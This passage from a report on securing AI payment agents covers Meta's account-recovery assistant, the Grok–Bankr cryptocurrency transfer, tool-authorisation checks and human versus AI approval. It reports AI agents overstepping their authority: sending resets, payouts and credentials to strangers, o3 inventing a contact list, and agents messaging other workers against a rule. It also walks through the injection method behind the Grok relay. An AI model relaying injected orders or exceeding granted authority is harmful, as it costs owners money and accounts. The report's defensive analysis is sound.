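AIGDoc's sets are half fake, but almost all the documents a company receives are genuine, so a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives 100,000 documents, of which 100 are fake, and that its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine documents. The detector would flag 95 fakes and 1,998 genuine documents.

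| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged documents that are really fake is

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

There are about 21 false alarms for every fake caught. If the company automatically blocked every flagged document, it would refuse 1,998 genuine ones to stop 95 fakes, and would still miss five. Some of those genuine documents would be invoices from suppliers who are owed money.

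The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 documents were fake, about 32% of the flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would have nearly the same effect. The detector in the illustration is much better than those Fu and colleagues tested. On documents, DDA caught 59.4% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images. At those rates, the company would catch about 59 fakes and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.2% of its flags would be correct. Most of the 1% of receipts that Concur flagged could likewise be genuine.

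A detector can still help staff decide which documents to examine more closely. In the illustration, a flagged document is about 45 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random, and staff would have to review 2,093 documents instead of 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 174 hours. But the reviewers need evidence beyond the image. If they judge by eye and do no better than the professionals in Milliman's study, they will release about half of the fakes the detector caught.

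### What a forensic test leaves open

A forensic test checks how a file was made and whether anyone has altered it, but a payment agent has to decide whether the company should send this amount to this account. The agent may not examine the image at all, because other software often extracts the text first and passes only that to the model, so any flaws in the fonts or paper texture are lost. A company that wants the image examined needs a separate step before the agent decides. *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, from the software firm SAS, describes the firm building a screening system of this kind for an insurer with a surge of fraudulent receipts.

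Even a perfect detector of altered or AI-generated files would miss some fraud. A fraudster can create the £48,000 invoice in ordinary invoicing software. The file would be neither altered nor AI-generated, so a forensic test would correctly pass it. The photograph that appeared in 44 insurance claims could also have been a real one, unedited in every claim.

AppZen's chief executive told the New York Times that employees commonly make their first fake receipt to cover a real expense, perhaps because they lost the original. Flagging such a receipt as fake would be correct, but the company may well owe the employee the money.

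Some generators label their images with a signed record of how they were made or a watermark hidden in the pixels. A screenshot removes the attached record, and Wu and colleagues point out that an image without a watermark may be a real photograph or come from a generator that doesn't add one. Even a valid label wouldn't establish that a transaction took place.

AIGDoc's results show that detectors catch many generated documents, which contradicts PYMNTS's claim that AI-made receipts contain nothing to detect. PYMNTS also argues that matching receipts to card records is the only defence left. The card record is still better evidence, because it comes from the payment network and the employee can't edit it. If it shows no purchase at that restaurant on that day, it doesn't matter how convincing the receipt looks. The manufacturer has no equivalent record to check its supplier's new bank account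 against.

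## Permission to use a tool without a check on the request: Meta's account recovery assistant

Unlike the manufacturer, Meta had a record to check requests against, because Instagram, which it owns, keeps users' email addresses on file. In spring 2026, Meta's AI support assistant sent password reset links to strangers because the system didn't properly compare the address in an account recovery request with the one on file. A payment agent needs the same kind of check.

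### What Meta told the attorneys general

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that people locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. If the address they gave didn't match the account, the system should have rejected the request. Because of a bug, it sent the link anyway, even to addresses that had never belonged to the account. Whoever received the link could set a new password. They could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

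Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Hackers may have known of the vulnerability before the breach. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the incident, notes that Meta announced that same month that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts.

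Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method spread through several Telegram channels that day. That weekend, hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The hackers said they had also taken short usernames that could resell for more than half a million dollars. Meta confirmed the White House hack but didn't explain how it happened, so the link to the assistant rests on the timing and the hackers' claims.

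The Maine filing lists 20,225 affected people, including 30 in Maine. In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users, Meta says it counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of these people may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* instead reports "at least" 20,225, which wrongly presents the upper bound as a minimum. The caveat suggests that Meta's records didn't always distinguish a thief's reset from an owner's.

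### Whether two-factor authentication held

According to some reports, the hackers defeated two-factor authentication. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, makes this claim in the headline of its account of the incident, *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), and The Decoder makes it in *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. CPO Magazine cites victims who said the same.

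The better evidence suggests that the hackers did not take over protected accounts. Meta says an intruder could log in only if the owner had left the protection off. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the method said it failed on protected accounts. They had little reason to understate what they could do. On 10 June Engadget corrected its article to say that hackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

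The correction may explain the conflict. The hackers could request a reset without the second proof of identity, but they needed it to log in. An owner who received an unexpected reset email, or found that a password no longer worked, could easily conclude that two-factor authentication had failed. Meta's total can't show whether the individual complaints were correct, because it leaves out everyone who had two-factor authentication. The CyberSec Guru also described other takeover methods in use at the time, so hackers might have used one of those to take over a protected account.

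### A faulty check or a persuaded assistant

Meta and the reporters disagree about what went wrong. In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". In Meta's version, the language model forwarded a request and ordinary software failed to reject it.

Most press reports describe a stranger persuading the assistant to hand over an account. Krebs on Security describes the hackers' video, in which the attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant then sends that address a one-time code, which allows a password reset. Inside Retail reports that security experts told Reuters that hackers had persuaded the assistant to reset credentials without independently verifying identity.

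The video can't show which explanation is right, because the conversation would look the same whether Meta had relied on the model or on the software behind it to identify the owner. Meta knows its own code, but it has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than a product it was promoting. In its letter, Meta describes a reset link going to the wrong address but doesn't say whether the assistant could also add a new address to an account, as the video appears to show.

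Commentators also disagreed about whether to call this prompt injection. The Decoder does, on the grounds that a language model can't reliably tell harmless requests from malicious ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies, and blames the decision to connect a support bot to a process that let it hand over an account in one step. Willison's reading fits the facts better. The hacker was the assistant's own user, who falsely claimed to own the account and asked for the kind of help the assistant existed to give, rather than hiding an instruction in a document it was reading for somebody else.

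Both explanations describe a confused deputy. In the notation of Siu and colleagues,

(requester, account) ∉ R, while (recovery system, account) ∈ R.

The requester had no right to the account, but the recovery system had the authority to reset its password. Meta gave the system that authority and the requester supplied the address, much as Tymshare's compiler had its own permission to write files and took the file name from a customer. The account's owner loses control whether Meta or the reporters are right about where the confusion occurred. If Meta is right, the deputy is the whole recovery system and the confusion occurred in its code, whereas if the reporters are right, it occurred in the model.

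The case fits the formal definition better than the £48,000 invoice does, because the person who started the task was the one without the right. The fit is still imperfect because Siu and colleagues assume that the system has authenticated the user, whereas account recovery exists for people who can't log in. The system can't just use the requester's permissions, because it hasn't yet identified the requester.

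### The selfie videos

Some reports claim that hackers used AI-made videos of account owners to pass identity checks. If true, these videos would be synthetic inputs of the kind discussed above. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reported on 1 June that Meta had asked some users for a selfie and that hackers had used AI to get past this, but named no source. The Decoder adds that the hackers ran the victim's public photographs through a video generator. It attributes this to The CyberSec Guru, whose evidence consists of images from X.

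Neither Meta's letter nor Krebs on Security's description of the video mentions selfie checks. The claim could still be true, because Meta's letter is short and also omits the reports that hackers disguised their location to appear close to the owner. But nobody has published evidence that fake videos played a part in the 20,225 cases. The bug Meta describes didn't require a forgery. The request contained only a username and a working email address, so a detector of fake images would have had nothing to examine.

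### Being allowed to call a tool and being allowed to make this call

Meta's assistant was supposed to send reset links, but not to send one for this account to that address. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that software for building agents commonly controls which tools an agent can use but doesn't check the individual request.

The paper's term for control over tools is capability gating. The word "capability" is confusing here, because a capability in Hardy's sense identifies a particular resource, while a capability gate only decides which tools are on the agent's menu. Checking the individual request is per-call authorisation. For a reset tool that takes an account and an email address, the two conditions might be written as

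tool access: reset ∈ T

authorisation: email ∈ E(account)

where T is the set of tools the agent may call and E(account) is the set of addresses on file for that account. Software can also check that the address is in a valid format, but a thief's address is usually as well formed as the owner's. If the system tests only the tool's name and the format of the details, the model's output becomes the authorisation.

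Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, examined the public code of three products that developers use to connect language models to tools. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks the format of the values the model supplies, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets a developer restrict the types of action available and the permissions of the agent's key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other details the model supplies. By default, none of the three checked those values against a fixed policy and refused the call if the check failed.

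To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant system with a tool for changing the account that receives the merchant's money. The test used a prewritten tool call with an attacker's account as the new destination, rather than a live model's output, so that it would run the same way each time. The change went through under LangChain's default settings, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that checks details such as the account against a list the operator has approved. ScopeGate blocked the call before the tool ran because the account wasn't on the list.

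The three products are designed to leave authorisation to the developer, who can add a check or require human approval, so these results don't reveal a hidden flaw in them. The study didn't examine the software on Stripe's own servers or establish how many companies have left the check out. No published account says that Meta used any of these products. Meta's letter implies that the company meant to have a check and that the check failed, while the study concerns products that don't include one.

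The risk depends partly on how often a model proposes a bad tool call. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Companies are likely to prefer cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support, though the paper has no data on which models they use. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

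ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adjusted its attempts after each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten is too few to show that the program rarely blocks legitimate calls, because a check that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests. One of the tests found a bug in an early version, which let through an amount that wasn't a number. Meta's letter gives another example of how fixed rules can contain bugs.

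ScopeGate's published procedure compares each detail of a request with a separate list of permitted values, so it would need a change to handle Meta's case. If Meta had used one list of all the addresses on file, a thief could have passed the check by giving the address for the thief's own Instagram account. The rule has to check that the address belongs to the account in the request. A payment system likewise has to check that a bank account belongs to the supplier it is paying, not just to some approved supplier.

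Mellafe Zuvic also insists that the approved values come from outside the model and stay unchanged throughout the conversation. This requirement matters if the hackers' video is accurate, because an assistant that can add an address to an account could add the thief's, and a later check would then find that address on file. A payment agent with permission to edit supplier records could defeat its own check in the same way.

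### Meta's repairs and the invoice

Meta says on 31 May it disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links the code had produced. It put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory security check and told users to reset their passwords. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to make the system compare email addresses with existing account information before starting any reset. It also began a review of similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date of the notices to users, almost three weeks after the discovery.

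Some people doubted that the fix had worked. Android Authority reported that the password on app researcher Jane Manchun Wong's main account changed again after Meta announced the fix. Meta's spokesman said that some users might receive reset notifications, so Meta's own clean-up may have caused some of the later alarms. The CyberSec Guru relayed a claim posted on X that Meta had only hidden the feature, which contradicts Meta's statement that it removed the code.

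None of the repairs listed in the letter changes the language model. This is consistent with Meta's diagnosis, but it would also make sense if the reporters' version were correct, because a working check would refuse the thief's address no matter how persuasive the conversation had been.

Meta controls Instagram's login system, so it could cancel links and lock accounts after the fact. The manufacturer can't take back £48,000 from a fraudster's bank by itself, so it has more reason than Meta to check the details before its agent acts. Permission to use the payment tool doesn't mean that £48,000 should go to this account.

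The same comparison would also block a payment to a supplier that really had changed banks, just as Meta's repaired check will block an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox. According to The CyberSec Guru, replacing a lost email address was one of the jobs Meta had given the assistant. Someone still has to verify who controls the new email address or bank account.

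## When one agent's output becomes another agent's order: the Grok and Bankr transfer

Meta's assistant took its requests directly from the people who wanted the accounts, but when agents work in a chain, the one that moves the money may never deal with the person who made the original request. On 4 May 2026, a stranger on X got the chatbot Grok to relay a payment order to a second agent, Bankr, which sent the stranger 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

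### From a public post to a transfer

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers X users in public replies. Bankrbot belongs to another company, Bankr, which lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including Grok's, but nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

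CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the incident in four stages. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership, a unique digital token that expanded the wallet's ability to transfer funds. The attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and posted the plain English version in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer, so the attacker didn't need the wallet's private key.

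The attacker's post is no longer online, so CryptoSlate relied on what other people had posted about it. Accounts also differ on the membership token. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker found it already in the wallet. BeInCrypto, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) report that the attacker gave it to Grok. If a gift could unlock the wallet's transfer powers, a stranger could increase Grok's authority before misusing it. The blockchain should show which version is correct, because it records when a token reaches a wallet and which address sent it.

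The attacker quickly moved the DRB to another wallet and sold it. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that he would discuss the rest with the DRB community. The remaining 20% is worth about $31,000 to $40,000 at the reported values. Some reports describe it as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force calls the episode theft and says the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details, which would mean that the refund depended on identifying the attacker.

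### The block that Bankr lost

Bankr had dealt with this problem before. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) traces DRB to 7 March 2025, when an X user asked Grok to name a new token and then launched it through Bankr. The launch gave Grok's wallet a share of the trading fees. Later that day, another user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (Ethereum's currency) of those fees. 0xDeployer then announced that "Bankr will no longer be responding to Grok". ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* attributes the decision to the 17 tokens that users had launched with Grok's help, but the developer gave the safety of the fees as the reason in the announcement.

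The block was a fixed rule in Bankr's code, so it didn't depend on a model recognising an attack. According to 0xDeployer, it was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote its agent and didn't carry the block over. A routine test that sent the new version a harmless command from Grok's account would have revealed the omission.

Bankr has since put a stricter block on Grok's account. It has also pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X. These controls depend on an owner turning them on, and Grok's wallet had no administrator to do that.

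### Which agent was the confused deputy

Bankrbot sent the money, but Grok fits the formal definition better. In the notation of Siu and colleagues,

(stranger, wallet) ∉ R, while (Grok, wallet) ∈ R.

The stranger was logged in to X and started the task by posting to Grok, so this case meets the definition more fully than the Meta case or the £48,000 invoice case. Bankrbot does not meet the first half of the condition, because its user was Grok's account, which Bankr's rules allowed to spend from the wallet.

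Decoding a message is ordinary work for a chatbot. It became dangerous because Bankr had attached a wallet to Grok's account and treated Grok's replies as commands. Similarly, Tymshare's compiler routinely wrote output to files that users named, which became dangerous because the compiler had been given permission to write to the directory that held the billing file.

Bankrbot treated a stranger's request as the owner's order because it checked only who had posted the reply. X could confirm that the reply came from Grok's account, but that didn't make it Grok's own instruction. The stranger's post was still public when Grok answered it, so Bankr could have designed its bot to check who had prompted the reply.

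### Six steps from an inbox to a payment

The same loss can happen inside a single company. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a read-only task ends in a payment. The table shows what happens to the read-only limit at each of the example's six steps.

| Step | What happens | The read-only limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Implied by the request |
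| 2 | The main agent opens a message that contains an outsider's text | Still in the main agent's context |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | Still there, and in conflict with the text |
| 4 | The main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent | Lost, because the main agent doesn't pass it on |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | Absent |
| 6 | The payment service confirms which agent called it | Absent, and the service can't recover it |

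The limit disappears at the fourth step, but it was already weak because the user never wrote "read only" in a form that software could enforce. The main agent's model had to infer from a request for a summary that it should not make payments. The finance agent's only information about the task was the new message that the main agent wrote to it. Surapani and colleagues call the resulting action "authenticated but semantically detached" from what the user authorised.

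The payment service can't fix this at the sixth step because an ordinary credential identifies the agent and the kinds of operation it may perform, but doesn't record which task the payment serves or whose words led to it.

Unlike with the supplier's new bank account, the company already has the missing information, because the main agent's records contain both the user's request and the email. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system needs to track who delegated authority to whom separately from where the information behind an action came from. In their example, the finance agent receives neither piece of information.

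One proposed remedy is a credential whose permissions can be narrowed at each hand-off. With macaroons, an existing design, the holder can add restrictions before passing the credential on. The main agent could give the finance agent a credential that works only for reading invoices, and the payment service would reject it. Newer designs also record how each credential derives from the one before. Surapani and colleagues describe the versions made for agents as early proposals that need tool providers to adopt them and agree on a common way to express a task's limits. The restriction would be safer if ordinary software added it at the start of the task, because a model already acting on the email's request might leave it out.

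### Why the receiving agent accepts the request

A human finance clerk might ask a colleague why a request for a summary had turned into a payment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) think language models are particularly unlikely to do this. Their Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, attributes this to the models' "implicit trust in upstream output". Developers generally train models to help whoever prompts them, without questioning that person's authority, so a model tends to treat another agent's prompt as a sanctioned request.

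Developers often recommend structured hand-offs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues rate these among the most effective controls against misunderstandings. In their example, a travel-booking agent receives a vague note and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. An empty field for the departure airport would have made the agent stop and ask. Fraud is harder to catch this way, because a payment form can be complete even when the account number is the thief's. The form would also need a field for where the account number came from, and the model should not fill it in.

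Agents that trust each other's output can make mistakes even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

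A payment system could make a similar mistake if one agent copied a false account number from an invoice into the supplier's file. The number would then look more trustworthy to the next agent than it did on the invoice, even though nobody had checked it.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the authority its part of the task needs and checking authorisation again before every privileged action. That check should confirm that the person or organisation the agent works for really approved the request. It would have caught the payment in the six-step example, because the user could have refused it. The check is harder to apply to Grok's wallet, which Bankr had tied to a chatbot's account with no person in charge. A sensible default for such a wallet is to refuse every command from the account, as Bankr's original block did.

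### Whether other models repeat the mistake

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline simulations. Each had a control version that removed the suspected cause and kept the task. The study ran 108 simulations of 96 incidents on five models, and judged harm by the final state of the files, messages or accounts, ignoring what the agent said it had done. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause present, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

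None of the five current models repeated the Grok transfer, though Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make this mistake, which is encouraging but goes a little beyond the evidence. They ran most simulations only three times per model, and when no session caused harm, they put the upper limit on the true rate of harm at 11% to 20%. The rebuilt incident is also a fixed attack, which is a weaker test than an adaptive one, and the simulation could not include Bankr's own logs.

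Agents still caused a lot of harm when nothing limited their authority. The table shows how often sessions ended in harm for two of the causes in the study, untrusted instructions and unchecked authority. Untrusted instructions include prompt injection. Unchecked authority means that an agent could take a serious action without the confirmation, limit or narrower permission that a human process would have required.

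| Model | Untrusted instructions | Unchecked authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 43% |

The two columns come from different incidents, with 43 simulations for the first and 19 for the second, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each incident was to reproduce. Laboratories may also have trained their models against well-known injection attacks. Even so, the gap is in the same direction for all five models, which suggests that a model can become good at ignoring strangers' orders and still spend money it shouldn't. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes such a case. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent its entire holding of one token, which its operator valued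 at about $450,000. The operator reported the transfer as an error.

Seven of the nine multi-agent simulations reproduced the harm with statistical support. This isn't strong evidence about relayed payment orders, because only three of the catalogue's eight multi-agent incidents stemmed from untrusted instructions.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to keep a full record of hand-offs. They put 70 agents in separate containers and withheld a necessary key from half of them. The configuration listed a shared message board, though nobody had told the agents to use it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests there. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 posted anyway. No key changed hands, because none of the agents that held one opened the board. But a company that logs only its official hand-offs would miss messages like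 these.

### An experiment with four agents

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an agent in the middle of a chain approves something it shouldn't. In their system, a fixed program called the Supervisor routes each task. A Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out. The Researcher and Validator run on the same Gemma 4 model. The Executor can change a real database of 1,000 email records, so the team could see whether an attack had any effect.

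The study used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each three times in every main condition. One attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely stated that the task was already approved. The Validator received a summary of the document without being told where it came from.

The defence made the Executor perform two checks of its own. It required a signed token, valid once and only for that task, and it looked up whether a separate policy allowed the action. Safin and colleagues measured the attack at two points:

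review bypassed = unsafe tasks that got past the Validator ÷ unsafe tasks attacked

unsafe actions = unsafe tasks carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks

| Attack | Executor's checks | Review bypassed | Unsafe actions | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
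| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The bypass rate was 100% by design because the replacement program never reviewed anything. That rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool a real Validator. The useful finding is that the Executor stopped every unsafe task while the attacker fully controlled the Validator.

Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks, against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone stopped no attacks, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. The policy alone worked as well as both checks together. A valid signature showed that an approval came from someone with the key, just as X could show that a reply came from Grok's account, but neither established that the action was allowed. A token could still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing approvals,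 but the experiment didn't test this.

The main policy was a copy of the answer key the researchers used to score the tasks, so its perfect result was guaranteed. They repeated the test with a short handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the answers, and this list also stopped every unsafe task. But the same team wrote both the tasks and the list, and a company's real tasks would be less tidy than 60 examples with 13 types of action.

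The false approval in a document never got an unsafe task past the Validator, even with the Executor's checks off, but it led the Validator to reject 49.1% of safe tasks. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, to remove claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary. The share of safe tasks rejected fell to 7.4%. The Validator also began to approve 4.2% of unsafe tasks, which the Executor's policy stopped. The false approvals were deliberately obvious, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests with adaptive emails suggest that subtler false approvals would get past a Validator more often.

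A policy like the handwritten list would have prevented the payment in the six-step example, provided the task had been marked as read-only. It would not stop the £48,000 invoice, because it checks only the type of action and the resources involved.

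## Human approval and AI approval compared

When no fixed rule can determine whether a payment is genuine, companies usually leave the decision to a person. But people have approved very large payments to fraudsters too, sometimes after taking a step they thought would confirm the request.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, describes the case without naming the firm. Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public clips of the chief financial officer, so no real conversation took place. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the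 meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the employee was the only real person on the call and made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The loss was about HK$200 million, or roughly US$25 million. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives it as HK$25 million, apparently a US dollar figure mislabeled as Hong Kong dollars.

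In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that the fraudsters compromised none of the company's systems and calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering".

The employee's recognition of colleagues failed as a check. Dezeen reports that the employee was suspicious at first but felt reassured by people who looked and sounded familiar. The call made a doubtful email believable, although the same fraudsters had supplied both.

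The employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. Asking headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented all 15. Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request, as here, through a channel that the request did not supply.

Hong Kong's police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller in conversation. A recording would fail both tests, but a live imitation might pass. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though he didn't find it very convincing. People can't rely on spotting a good deepfake. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts human accuracy at identifying deepfakes at 55% to 60%.

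### A fake chief executive and a fake lawyer

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly used live calls and took about $129 million. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) says police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and that extradition requests are pending. "Super intelligence" is the release's term for AI. No court has tested the allegations.

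Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) describes how the group allegedly worked. One member posed as the chief executive and contacted an employee about a confidential deal, using AI to imitate the executive's voice or face on calls. The employee was then told to speak to a lawyer at a large international firm, supposedly working on the same deal. Another member played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to wire the money.

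*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the indictment. The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked one up would find a real person at a real firm. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for his calls as a lawyer. The script stressed confidentiality and included an answer for an employee who asked whether any colleagues knew about the deal.

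An employee who spoke to the lawyer got a second opinion, as a careful person would, but this check failed because the caller had chosen the lawyer. Ringing the chief executive on a number the company already held would have exposed the fraud, as would ringing the law firm's published number and asking for the lawyer by name.

The employee at one target, a New York investment bank, authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but its back office stopped the payment. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't include the reason the back office intervened. It may have applied a routine rule, or someone may have had doubts. Either way, the employee who had heard the fake voices was not the only person who decided whether the payment went through.

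Most of the companies the group targeted apparently didn't pay. According to the Associated Press report *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026), the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. The six victims the Justice Department lists lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million total would mean about 24 victims, or around 1% of the targets. The number could be higher if the unlisted losses were smaller, and many of the targets may never have answered the first email.

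### People who approve almost everything

Most approvals are for routine requests in a long series, without elaborate deception. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks its user's permission before it runs certain commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97%.

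Most of the commands are safe, so someone who read every prompt closely might also approve 97% of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers swapped in a dangerous command that looked like a routine request. They gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each command may run.

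The website hyrax.dev reports that 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed flat. Late in a long session, the testers were doing little better than someone rejecting 3% of prompts at random, who would catch 3% of the dangerous ones.

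This is the best evidence that an AI approver can outperform a person, and the gap is too large to dismiss. But Anthropic makes the product that did better, and the testers may have had less to lose than people working on their own files. The task also suits a classifier, because an approver can recognise a dangerous command by reading it carefully. However carefully a clerk reads the £48,000 invoice, it won't show who owns the account.

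Auto mode also makes errors. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% (about nine) of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The last rate is imprecise because the sample is small.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like ordinary work but included sending the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences check an action against what the user seems to want, and here the request came from the user. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The Arup employee similarly received an order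 that seemed to come from someone entitled to give it.

People appear to pay attention when the question is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of that difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it still suggests that a company would get more careful review from its staff by asking them about a few changed bank accounts than about every invoice. Anthropic confined the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where most actions no longer needed permission, and this cut the number of prompts by 84%.

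### An AI supervisor that usually agreed

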